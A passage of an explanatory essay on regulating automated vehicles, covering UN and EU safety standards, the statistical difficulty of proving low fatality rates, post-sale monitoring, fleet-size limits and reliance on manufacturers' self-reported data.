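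Whether Car B meets the UN standard depends on whether "at least as safely" applies overall or in each situation. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard. They could use a model driver, as in Regulation No. 157, or define good behaviour directly, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with different arguments.

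After a vehicle's release, authorities do not have a crash rate for careful drivers, so they cannot compare a fleet's rate with it. They can compare the fleet's rate with the average for human drivers, but that would not show whether Car A was breaking the rule.

A footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but compliance is hard to prove. By the RAND method, showing it with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

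### Approval and the uncertainty that remains

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) objects that the EU's 2022 regulation never resolves the uncertainty during approval. Regulators limit where the cars may drive, test their overall behaviour because they cannot inspect all of the workings, and leave the rest to road tests and surveillance after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes members of the public subjects in an experiment that does not end. His criticism of the EU rules applies at least as well to the UN texts, which rely even more openly on monitoring.

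This is hard to dispute as a description. Regulators answer that no approval process could do better, because the rarest failures appear only after more driving than anyone can complete before release. Monitoring at least alerts the authorities to those failures, and they can then demand changes. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, similarly treats the rules as a beginning and not as final validation of the technology.

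That answer justifies monitoring but does not fully meet the objection, because pedestrians have not agreed to take part. How much this matters depends largely on how many people are hurt before the authority stops the cars. Suppose a fault causes one serious injury per million hours, and the authority needs three injuries to notice it and another 30 days to act. With 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day, three injuries take 200 days on average, and about half an injury more occurs in the next 30 days. With 150,000 cars, three injuries take two days, and 45 more occur in the next 30. Limits on fleet size therefore protect the public in a way that monitoring cannot, and lifting them makes a fast response far more important.

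Authorities would prefer not to wait for injuries. The European Commission has tested warning signs of crashes on an American set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but the recordings show human drivers, who often follow too closely before they crash. An automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian may show no such sign beforehand.

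Monitoring also depends on what companies report. In the UN scheme, manufacturers collect and submit most of the evidence about their own cars. Cruise likewise reported on its own cars, and its first reports left out that one had dragged the pedestrian. The UN texts require vehicles to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, so an authority can check a manufacturer's account if it has reason to doubt it.
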